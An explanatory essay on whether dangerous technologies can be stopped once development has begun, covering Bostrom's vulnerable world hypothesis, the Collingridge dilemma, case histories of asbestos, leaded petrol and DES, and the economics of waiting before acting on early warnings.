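# Can a dangerous technology be prevented once its development has started?

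## What does it mean to prevent a technology, and when has its development started?

Preventing a dangerous technology means keeping everyone from building or using it for as long as it stays dangerous. Governments, scientists and companies have tried to do all or part of this with nuclear weapons, biological weapons, human cloning and many lesser inventions. The question now applies to bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, which nobody has built yet, and to AI systems more powerful than today's, which several companies are building. In both cases, some experts fear harm that people would notice only after it had become irreversible.

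Full prevention is rare. Restraint, a decision by those who could build or use a technology to hold back, alone or together, is far more common. A country that cancels its own weapons programme has shown restraint, but it has not prevented the weapon if its neighbour finishes the same one.

### Five stages of development

No single event marks the start of a technology's development, so it helps to separate five stages. Most of them appear in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of the history of the atomic bomb in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

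1. A published idea. Somebody has described a mechanism that could plausibly work. Stopping the technology here means stopping the spread of knowledge, which is awkward. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, tried to persuade fellow physicists not to publish on it. A scientist in that position either hides the reason and persuades few colleagues, or explains it and spreads the dangerous idea further.
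2. Working components. The parts exist, often because someone wanted them for another purpose. Prevention now means stopping people from putting them together. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard and expensive to make, and that gives governments a choke point: a scarce input through which they can monitor or limit the whole technology.
3. A first working example. The Trinity test of 1945 ended all doubt that a bomb would work, and from then on prevention meant stopping copies. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. Spies helped, but on Bostrom's account the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them.
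4. Wide use. Prevention has turned into removal. Nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986.
5. Dependence. Industries, jobs and habits rest on the technology, and the cost of giving it up keeps growing, a process known as entrenchment. Fossil fuels are a better example here than the bomb. People at this stage seldom talk of preventing the technology at all. They talk of replacing it.

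The gaps between stages vary widely. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, when no available material would have made it work. Bell Labs did not apply to patent its working version until 1948.

The start of development is most sensibly dated from when somebody first spends money or labour on components with the finished technology in mind. Dating it from the published idea would mean that almost every technology has already started, while waiting for the first working example would miss the best chance to stop it. The definition still fails when the components accumulate without anyone having the finished technology in mind. Starting prevention early also has a drawback, because that is when people know least about what the technology will do (the Collingridge dilemma).

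### What counts as success

"Stopping" a technology can mean several things. A permanent ban forbids it with no end date, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does. A moratorium is an agreed halt that is temporary or open to review. A slowdown lets work continue at a slower pace. Abandonment means that a developer drops its own project, for whatever reason, without binding anyone else. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which ended in abandonment. A limit on use allows the technology to exist but restricts who may use it, or for what. Bostrom suggests such a limit for DNA synthesis, under which a few closely monitored providers would sell it as a service and the public could not buy the machines.

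Any form of prevention can be judged by whether development stops, how widely, and for how long. A policy can do well on one measure and badly on another. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns upheld a firearms ban for 250 years, by Maas's account, while the rest of the world went on making guns. The halt on human cloning has held worldwide, but so far only for about a generation.

How long a technology must be delayed to count as prevented depends on the danger. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers a destructive technique and closing when people can afford to protect themselves against it. If a vaccine against a germ takes ten years to develop, delaying the germ by twelve years is a complete success. If no protection is possible, the same delay only postpones the danger, though that may still be worthwhile.

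### Joy's call to give up some technologies

Whether people can stop a technology is a separate question from whether they should. Maas makes this distinction and points out that many of those most worried about advanced AI also expect enormous benefits from a safe version, so they might not want to give it up for good even if they could.

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine, that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons in two ways. Their products can copy themselves, so one accident multiplies. They also need no rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone could let a small group do immense damage. A self-copying technology might spread worldwide from its first working example without further human effort.

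Joy considered defensive shields but rejected them as too slow to build and about as dangerous as the threat. The only alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which took enormous effort to create but could then be easily duplicated by others. Joy conceded that enforcement would need inspection on an unprecedented scale, because companies rather than governments were doing most of the work, and that companies and citizens would resist the loss of privacy.

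Some of the essay's forecasts have held up better than others. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it did not happen. If governments had followed his advice in 2000, they might have closed off useful research to avoid a machine that nobody has managed to build. That is a reason to give up specific capabilities rather than whole fields. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He calls the issues in Joy's essay "surprisingly prescient" but rejects giving up whole areas of technology.

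### Will whatever can be built be built?

The usual reply to Joy is that relinquishment cannot work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave this reply within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000), arguing that the developments Joy feared were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Strong technological determinism is the claim that whatever can be built will be built, no matter what anyone decides.

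*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives a forceful recent version of the argument. Its authors write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. They therefore have something to gain from being believed, but the argument still deserves an answer. They argue that technologies form a tree of dependencies that people discover rather than design, so telescopes could not exist before ground lenses, or electric light before generators. They offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that societies with no contact develop similar technologies and institutions. In 1519, Cortés found that the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, after more than 10,000 years of separate history. The second is that inventors who do not know of each other reach the same result at about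 the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic.

How often separate teams make the same invention matters more than striking examples, which are easy to collect. Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies and concludes that independent teams invented "almost all of them" at nearly the same time. Brian Potter found a lower rate in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, where he looked for rivals to about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases (about 55%), someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 (about 38%), someone else had succeeded or come close.

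For ordinary research the rate is far lower. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several studies and settles on a 2–3% chance that another team gets to a typical scientific result first. Clancy then uses this to estimate how likely an abandoned idea is to be rediscovered. If there is a 3% chance each year that somebody else publishes the idea, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54% (0.97²⁰). At 2% it is 67%. But important ideas attract more people. If the yearly chance is 10%, which Clancy uses as an illustration and not as a measurement, the figure falls to 12%.

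These counts are good evidence that one scientist's refusal will rarely stop an important technology, but much weaker evidence for determinism. They all come from periods when rivals were free to compete, so they don't show what happens when a law or a treaty removes most of the inventors at once. The lists also contain only inventions that somebody made. Maas argues that historians and the public forget technologies that everyone left alone, or decide afterwards that such technologies could never have worked.

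Barnett and colleagues also retreat from the strong claim when they discuss human cloning. They grant that it looks like a real counterexample, and explain it by saying that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They conclude that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This narrower thesis is more plausible, but it depends on incentives, which can change.

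### Timing and order

Even determinists accept that a technology can be delayed. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers slow the water but do not keep it from the valley floor. For a dangerous technology, though, delay can be most of what matters. Bostrom makes this point in a form that a determinist can accept. Even if people will eventually develop every technology they can, he argues, it still matters whether the protection arrives before the weapon, and what kind of political order exists when the weapon arrives. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago similarly replies to Mechanize that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

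The disagreement is therefore over order. Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, and that inventions routinely appear soon after they become possible. The historical record is less regular than that. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, one of several long delays in Maas's survey. When the Cold War cut Soviet mathematicians off from American ones, each side went without some of the other's results for decades. Clancy recounts that Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

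Judgements about what is feasible can also change quickly. In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and said its creation had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He was calling for a slowdown rather than a halt, and his call does not prove that developers will slow down, but in January he had rejected substantial slowing as well as stopping.

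### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy.

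The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the gravest crimes. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

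Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, each of which would defeat prevention in a different way. In Type-1, mass destruction becomes too easy. If Szilard had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, every household would already have had the components, leaving no scarce material to restrict. A few members of what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, would have been enough to ruin many cities.

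Type-2 vulnerabilities do not depend on anyone being unusually malicious. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. If missile submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, neither Cold War superpower could have counted on being able to strike back, and both would have had reason to strike first. In Type-2b, many people each gain from doing something slightly damaging. Everyday industry, transport and farming might have led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming, instead of about three, if the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.

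A Type-0 technology carries a hidden risk of devastation. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that destroys the planet by starting to convert ordinary matter into "strange matter". Physicists put the chance of this at practically nil, but such calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Nobody would try to prevent a Type-0 technology, because even perfectly coordinated actors would mistakenly expect it to do more good than harm.

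Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a range. He also shows how a vulnerable world could look safe to its inhabitants. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of lightly coated magnesium, where the people living there would hardly know fire. Once they learned enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the landscape alight.

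### Giving up everything, or a few things

Bostrom's verdict on Joy's remedy has two parts. Giving up technological development in general looks "exceedingly unpromising", and it fails on both of the questions that Maas separates. It would require an end to inventive activity nearly everywhere, which is not realistic. If it did succeed, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. (Bostrom's own general remedies, far stronger policing and global governance, are drastic in other ways.)

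Limited curbs are different, because researchers can leave some branches of a technology undeveloped with little loss to anyone. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Any technique that produces weapons-grade material with less energy or in a smaller plant weakens one of the main barriers to building a nuclear bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that.

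A selective curb requires knowing which branch is dangerous before anyone has followed it to the end, but in the simple version of Bostrom's urn nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom therefore adds that the balls differ in texture, which gives some clue to their colour. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković wants to map the whole tree of possible technologies and mark the dangerous branches in advance. He compares this to repairing a car, which looks exceedingly unpromising to a layman but which a mechanic with a good mental map of the parts does daily. The comparison makes forecasting look easier than it is, because a mechanic works on a machine that somebody has already built. Forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. Joy expected assemblers that never came, while Ernest Rutherford, who knew nuclear physics as well as anyone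 alive, dismissed the extraction of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" in a 1933 speech. Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction.

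## Can a harm be prevented if it appears only after it cannot be undone?

Forecasts about new technologies have such a poor record that it is tempting to wait for evidence of harm and react to that instead. Whether this can work is a matter of timing. A reaction prevents the harm only if

*time to the first credible sign + response lag < time to the point of no return.*

We measure time from when people begin to use the technology. The response lag is the time between the first credible sign of harm and effective action, so it includes the time spent on research, lobbying, lawsuits and legislation. The point of no return is the moment after which stopping the technology would not prevent the harm.

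A late-appearing harm becomes visible only after it can no longer be undone, when even an instant response would fail, so people can prevent it only if they foresee it. It differs from a slow-onset harm, which builds up gradually and which people may notice while they can still stop it.

### A product whose use doubles every two years

Suppose that 1,000 people try a new product at its launch, that the number who have ever used it doubles every two years, and that everyone who uses it falls ill ten years later. When the first users fall ill, the total has doubled five times, to 32,000. If the government then needs six years to ban the product, the total doubles three more times and reaches 256,000.

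| Years after launch | People who have used the product | People already ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 (first illness) | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 16 (ban) | 256,000 | 8,000 |
| 26 | 256,000 | 256,000 |

On the day of the ban, only about 3% of the eventual victims are ill. The government has to ban a popular product based on those cases alone, and cases then keep rising for another ten years, as they would if the ban had failed. Every two years saved, in noticing the harm or in acting on it, halves the final number of victims. Slower growth in use would also greatly reduce the total. If use doubled every four years, it would have grown only 16-fold by the time of the ban.

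In this example each user passes a separate point of no return, so a late ban still protects everyone who has not yet tried the product. Other harms have a single point of no return for everyone. Suppose the product also damages an ecosystem, which collapses permanently once 100,000 people have used it, a little over 13 years after launch. If the first sign of harm appears in year 10 and the government takes six years to respond, it finishes in year 16, after the collapse. If an animal test had revealed the danger in year 5, the same government would have finished in year 11, more than two years before the collapse. A technology that copies itself may pass the point of no return when it is first released.

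The example also optimistically assumes that doctors recognise the first cases at once and trace them to the right product.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The example assumes that the response lag is six years however long people wait. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow". By his argument, the response lag grows as people wait to learn more about the effects.

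Entrenchment is the main reason for the longer lag, but Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* points out others that Collingridge described and later writers neglected. Competing firms or countries stop looking for alternatives and race to perfect the same design. Experts who depend on a technology's backers for commissions play down its faults. Planners can also fall into what Collingridge called the hedging circle, where they overestimate future demand for electricity to be on the safe side and build power stations to meet it. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity and use more, which makes the forecast come true.

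In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt identify three assumptions behind the dilemma. The first is that people can tell a technology's early phase from its late phase. The second is that they have knowledge about the technology only in the late phase, and the third is that they have power over it only in the early phase. Liebert and Schmidt doubt all three because research, development and use now overlap so much.

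The harms of a new technology can often be predicted before it is widely used. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that a new machine can do harm in a familiar way. Its effects may depend on the fuel it burns or the waste it leaves, and chemists can work those out in advance. Most of the successes in environmental regulation over four decades involved harms of this kind. Regulators still tended to start late, for example when millions of dirty cars were already on the road, but they caught up. The article adds that catching up counts as success only if nothing in nature collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

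Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest example of the dilemma, but its safety record has been better than that suggests. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and radiation may eventually kill about 4,000 more. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. Nuclear engineers could build in several layers of protection, there were few plants, and people feared a meltdown from the start, an advantage that is missing when nobody expects the harm.

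The assumption about power, by contrast, makes early control look too easy, because a technology can have rich and determined backers before it has any customers. Political pressure can also bias the evidence. Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters, whose work on fisheries the same article discusses, argued that when scientists are unsure how many fish a fleet can safely catch, politics pushes them towards the more optimistic estimates.

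### Choosing technologies that are easy to correct

Collingridge argued that, since mistakes are unavoidable, people should respond to the dilemma by favouring technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He called the cost of correcting a mistake the control cost. Genus and Stirling explain that the warning signs of a high control cost are long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these signs in nuclear power, the US space shuttle, prefabricated tower blocks and big irrigation schemes. A country that builds many small power plants instead of a few giant ones may pay more for electricity, but it can still reverse its decision.

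This remedy shortens the response lag and can delay the point of no return. Its main advantage is that planners can use it before anyone knows what the harm will be, because they can assess how hard a technology would be to withdraw without foreseeing how it will go wrong.

Genus and Stirling admire the approach but find two gaps in it. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to share in decisions, but never explained how to identify them or give them real influence against powerful companies. Small, reversible steps are also hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change that require large, urgent ones. Genus and Stirling suggest that small steps can add up to a transformation, but accept that the tension remains.

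Collingridge's rule was to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps. Some of the most dangerous technologies, such as a self-copying organism that could survive outside the laboratory, have no reversible version. For these, his rule amounts to advice not to build them, and whoever gives that advice has to persuade others without the evidence that normally persuades people.

### Three harms that governments stopped late

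The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published two volumes of case histories called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. Each case history in the 2001 volume had to cover when the first credible scientific warning came, what governments did about it and what that cost. Three substances from the two volumes show that delays can occur at very different points.

| | Start | First warning | Strong evidence | End of use | Scale of harm |
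|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 (lung scarring), 1955 (lung cancer), 1960 (mesothelioma) | 1998–99 (British and EU bans) | 250,000–400,000 deaths expected in western Europe over 35 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1979 (children's intelligence) | 1986 (US), 2000 (Europe) | About 68 million US children with toxic exposure, 1927–87 |
| DES in pregnancy | 1940s | 1953 (no benefit found) | 1971 (cancer in daughters) | 1970s and early 1980s | A rare cancer in about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters |

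### Asbestos

Commercial asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that in 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. In 1899 the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in his room when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but said the disease was now less likely because factories took more care over dust. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers, and the inquiry left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases.

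The first proper survey of asbestos workers, in 1930, covered 363 people and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. (Imperial College London's *The Asbestos Story* (2018) gives a higher figure, four-fifths.) The survey found no cases among those with less than four years in the job, so a study of only recent recruits would have made asbestos look safe.

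Britain introduced asbestos dust controls in 1931. Imperial College London reports that workers in one factory said they could now see the clock on the wall. But the rules covered only part of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them before 1969. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving asbestos workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the company that had asked for the study tried to suppress it. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. Of 47 patients, 45 had been near asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which took about 40 years to appear.

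Gee and Greenberg use the term "latency lacuna" for the trap created by the long delay between exposure and illness. Workers fall ill from asbestos dust they breathed 20 to 40 years earlier. By then the factories are cleaner, so the company can say that the danger has passed, and nobody can show otherwise for another 20 to 40 years. Murray made this claim in 1906, and others repeated it for most of the century. Visitors to asbestos plants also heard about healthy old workers who still came to the pensioners' party, but these accounts left out the workers who had died.

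The harm from asbestos appeared too late for each victim of mesothelioma, but not for society as a whole, because the first warning came some 75 years before European imports peaked in the mid-1970s. The delay that mattered most was between the warning and the response. Action against asbestosis in 1930 would also have prevented many cancers that nobody yet knew about. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that even a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 expected victims in the Netherlands.

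### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol drew a health warning before it went on sale. General Motors wanted an additive to stop engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley promoted alcohol blends in 1921, then switched to tetraethyl lead, which promised larger profits. As Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang in the air of busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that the company had no experimental data.

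In 1924 workers making the lead additive for petrol began to hallucinate, and at least 11 died at three plants. The Surgeon General held a conference in May 1925 that lasted less than seven hours. There Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, a state health official and a paid consultant to the manufacturer, argued instead that 27 months of sales should have been long enough for any poisonings to come to light.

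A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still cause disease, and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the companies paid for all the studies. The dominant expert was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry had founded. He found lead in workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican villagers, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless. Collingridge used the term "Kehoe problem" for the danger of letting one authority dominate a field. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary people were heavily contaminated with lead. He and his colleagues estimated that modern bodies held about 600 times as much lead as pre-industrial ones.

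Leaded petrol was phased out partly for a reason unrelated to health. In 1970 General Motors, which had introduced it, decided to fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so the company now needed unleaded fuel. In 1973 US regulators ordered a gradual reduction in the lead added to petrol. Manufacturers sued, and the regulators won on appeal in 1976. Strong evidence on low doses came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman, coauthor of the agency's chapter, compared children's development with the lead in their milk teeth and found a loss of about five IQ points.

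Between 1976 and 1980, refiners halved the lead they put into petrol, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Exposure was therefore reversible, but most of the damage to children's brains was permanent. The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. Leaded petrol had left the US market by 1986 and Europe by 2000, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

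### DES

DES (diethylstilboestrol) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors once prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Trials in 1953 showed that it did not work for certain groups of mothers and harmed them. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, doctors seem not to have grasped the result, regulators did nothing and companies kept selling the drug. Bans followed 20 to 30 years later, after researchers had found a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it.

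Of the three cases, DES is the closest to a late-appearing harm in the strict sense. No warning before 1971 pointed to the cancer it caused, which affected people who had not been born when their mothers took the drug and appeared when they were teenagers or young women. Researchers found the link largely by luck. Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston had eight young patients with a cancer that is very rare at that age, and the mothers of seven had taken DES. If the drug had caused the same number of cases of a common cancer, they might have gone unnoticed.

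The episode suggests that people can sometimes prevent a harm without foreseeing it, by checking whether the technology delivers its benefits. Doctors could have stopped using DES in 1953 simply because it did no good. Such a check is usually easier than finding all of a technology's harms, and a useless technology is not worth even an unknown risk.

### Learning from theory

Shortening the response lag is a political task, while finding the first credible sign earlier takes research. Of the four main ways to find it earlier, theory can give the earliest warning.

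In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the US atomic bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to set off fusion between nitrogen nuclei, which might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Such a reaction would have been impossible to stop from the moment it appeared. Teller's colleagues compared the energy the fusion would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. The losses were larger at every temperature, so any reaction would die out. The Trinity test went ahead in 1945 and did not ignite the atmosphere. When Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, they still recommended more work, because the reasoning was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

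The Castle Bravo test of 1954 was also the work of some of the world's best nuclear physicists. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but because they were mistaken about the lithium in the bomb, the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The physicists studying ignition needed only to show that the reaction would lose energy faster than it released it, so they could make pessimistic assumptions about anything they had not measured. Their successors at Castle Bravo had to predict the actual yield, which required a complete list of the reactions that mattered. An argument that holds even under pessimistic assumptions deserves more trust than a best estimate, but it can still be wrong if it omits a mechanism. Castle Bravo showed that a stated margin of error may leave out the chance that the whole model is wrong.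 Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not the ignition one.

Theory also fails to predict a harm when nobody has thought of its mechanism. The European Environment Agency calls this condition ignorance. It distinguishes ignorance from risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and from uncertainty, where they know only the outcomes. The agency suggests looking for crude warning signs that do not depend on knowing the mechanism. A chemical that is new to nature, spreads everywhere and takes decades to break down will be hard to remove if it turns out to be harmful, as happened with the gases that thinned the ozone layer.

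### Learning from tests and trials

Laboratory and animal tests can reveal a harm without exposing the public, but they easily miss harms that develop slowly. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test leaded petrol on animals, and the bureau announced in 1924 that the public was safe. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. The company making the additive also had the right to comment on and approve drafts.

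A longer test with more animals can still examine the wrong thing. Laboratories tested PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, in the form that factories produced. The European Environment Agency notes that the mixture building up in wild animals was more toxic than the one tested. Sometimes the important test comes too late to matter. British scientists identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, and a leading theory was that cattle had caught it from sheep. Experiments to see whether that could happen did not begin until 1996.

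Limited trials, which expose a small number of people first, are good at catching common effects that appear quickly. They can miss rarer ones. If none of the 252 people in a trial falls ill, the true risk could still be as high as 1.2% (at the usual 95% confidence level), or about 120,000 people among ten million users. They can also miss slow effects. A seven-month study cannot detect a disease that takes 20 years to appear, however many people take part. A trial can also follow the wrong people, as with DES, a drug given to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Finally, a trial protects the public only if the organisers can keep it small, which rules out field trials of anything that might copy itself and escape.

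### Learning from leading indicators

A leading indicator is something measurable that changes before the harm appears, such as lead in the blood. Tracking one is often the most promising approach to slow harms, because nobody has to fall ill first, but it works only if somebody knows what level is dangerous. In the 1960s, US health officials regarded a child's blood lead as elevated at 60 micrograms per decilitre. Researchers have since found effects on intelligence at 5, so doctors at the time were reassured by levels that were harmful.

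Indicators of harm also need an uncontaminated baseline. Kehoe compared workers contaminated with lead to slightly less contaminated ones, and the difference looked harmless. Patterson had to use deep-sea fish, ancient mummies and Greenland ice to find out what an uncontaminated level was. The unexposed population shrinks as a technology spreads, so it helps to take baseline measurements before the launch.

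Finally, somebody has to collect the data. According to the European Environment Agency, nobody surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the British food supply. Yet ministers kept citing the absence of evidence that BSE could harm people, and treated it as evidence of safety. A negative result is evidence of safety only if the study would probably have found the harm had it been there.

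### How many early warnings are false alarms?

In all these cases, the warnings were right. A government that acted on every warning would also restrict many harmless things, and whether it should act before there is proof depends partly on how many harmless things it would restrict.

The European Environment Agency's 2001 casebook cannot answer this question, because it covers only harms that governments missed. Its *Introduction* states that all 14 cases are false negatives, meaning things that governments wrongly considered harmless. The editors say they also wanted some false alarms and invited industry representatives to submit them. They looked at an American publication with about 25 candidates too, but the people who had recommended it declined to put forward the strongest half dozen, and the volume appeared without any false alarms. The editors also acknowledge that most of the authors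 had taken part in the events they describe. Morris Greenberg, for example, had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. This involvement gave the authors knowledge that outsiders lacked, but it also meant they were not neutral.

The 2013 volume was meant to fill the gap. It drew on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which used a literature search and expert interviews to find 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. In the agency's chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner accept only four of these as regulatory false alarms: the US swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. They class most of the others as real risks, unsettled scientific questions, or alarms that led to no regulation.

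Critics dispute how Hansen and colleagues sorted the alarms. A commentary published by Cambridge Network, a business organisation, calls the definition of a false alarm too narrow because it counts an alarm as false only if preventive action followed. Other critics say that Hansen and colleagues accepted some risks as real without evidence of actual or potential harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. The complaint about the definition is only partly fair, since researchers studying mistaken regulation have good reason to leave out alarms that led to no regulation. But learning how often warnings are right would require counting those alarms too.

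Four out of 88 is the share of accusations of false alarm that Hansen and Tickner upheld, so it doesn't measure how often early warnings, or even precautionary laws, turn out to be false alarms. The agency's 14 histories don't show that rate either. They would read the same if factory inspectors in Lucy Deane's day had issued a hundred warnings as credible as the one about asbestos and 95 had come to nothing. To find the rate, someone would have to collect warnings as they were first made, without knowing which came true, and track what happened after each one.

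## Is it reasonable to stop before the harm is proved?

Nobody knows how often early warnings are right, so a government that receives one has to decide without proof. Homeowners also act without proof when they insure against fires that will probably never happen. Whether stopping is reasonable depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, whether people could undo it, and what they would learn by waiting.

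### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines wild land that somebody wants to develop. Nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land untouched. If they leave it alone this year, they can still build next year, but if they build, they cannot restore the wilderness. A comparison of the expected costs and benefits of building today should therefore include the lost chance to use whatever people learn later. Claude Henry, a French economist, reached much the same conclusion in the same year. Economists call the value of that chance option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

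Suppose that a new technology yields a benefit of 2 as soon as somebody builds it. After that it yields another 10 if it is safe, which has a 90% chance, or causes a loss of 80 if it is not. The expected value of building now is

*2 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 80) = 3.*

The alternative is to wait, give up the 2 and do research in the meantime. If the technology is dangerous, the research reveals this with probability *q*, and it never raises a false alarm. People build later unless the research has found a danger. The expected value of waiting is

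*(0.9 × 10) − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 80 = 1 + 8q.*

Waiting is therefore better only when *q* exceeds 0.25. Waiting is worth 5 if the research finds the danger half the time, and 9 if the research is perfect. If the research is useless, waiting is worth 1, because people take the same gamble later and have lost 2 by waiting.

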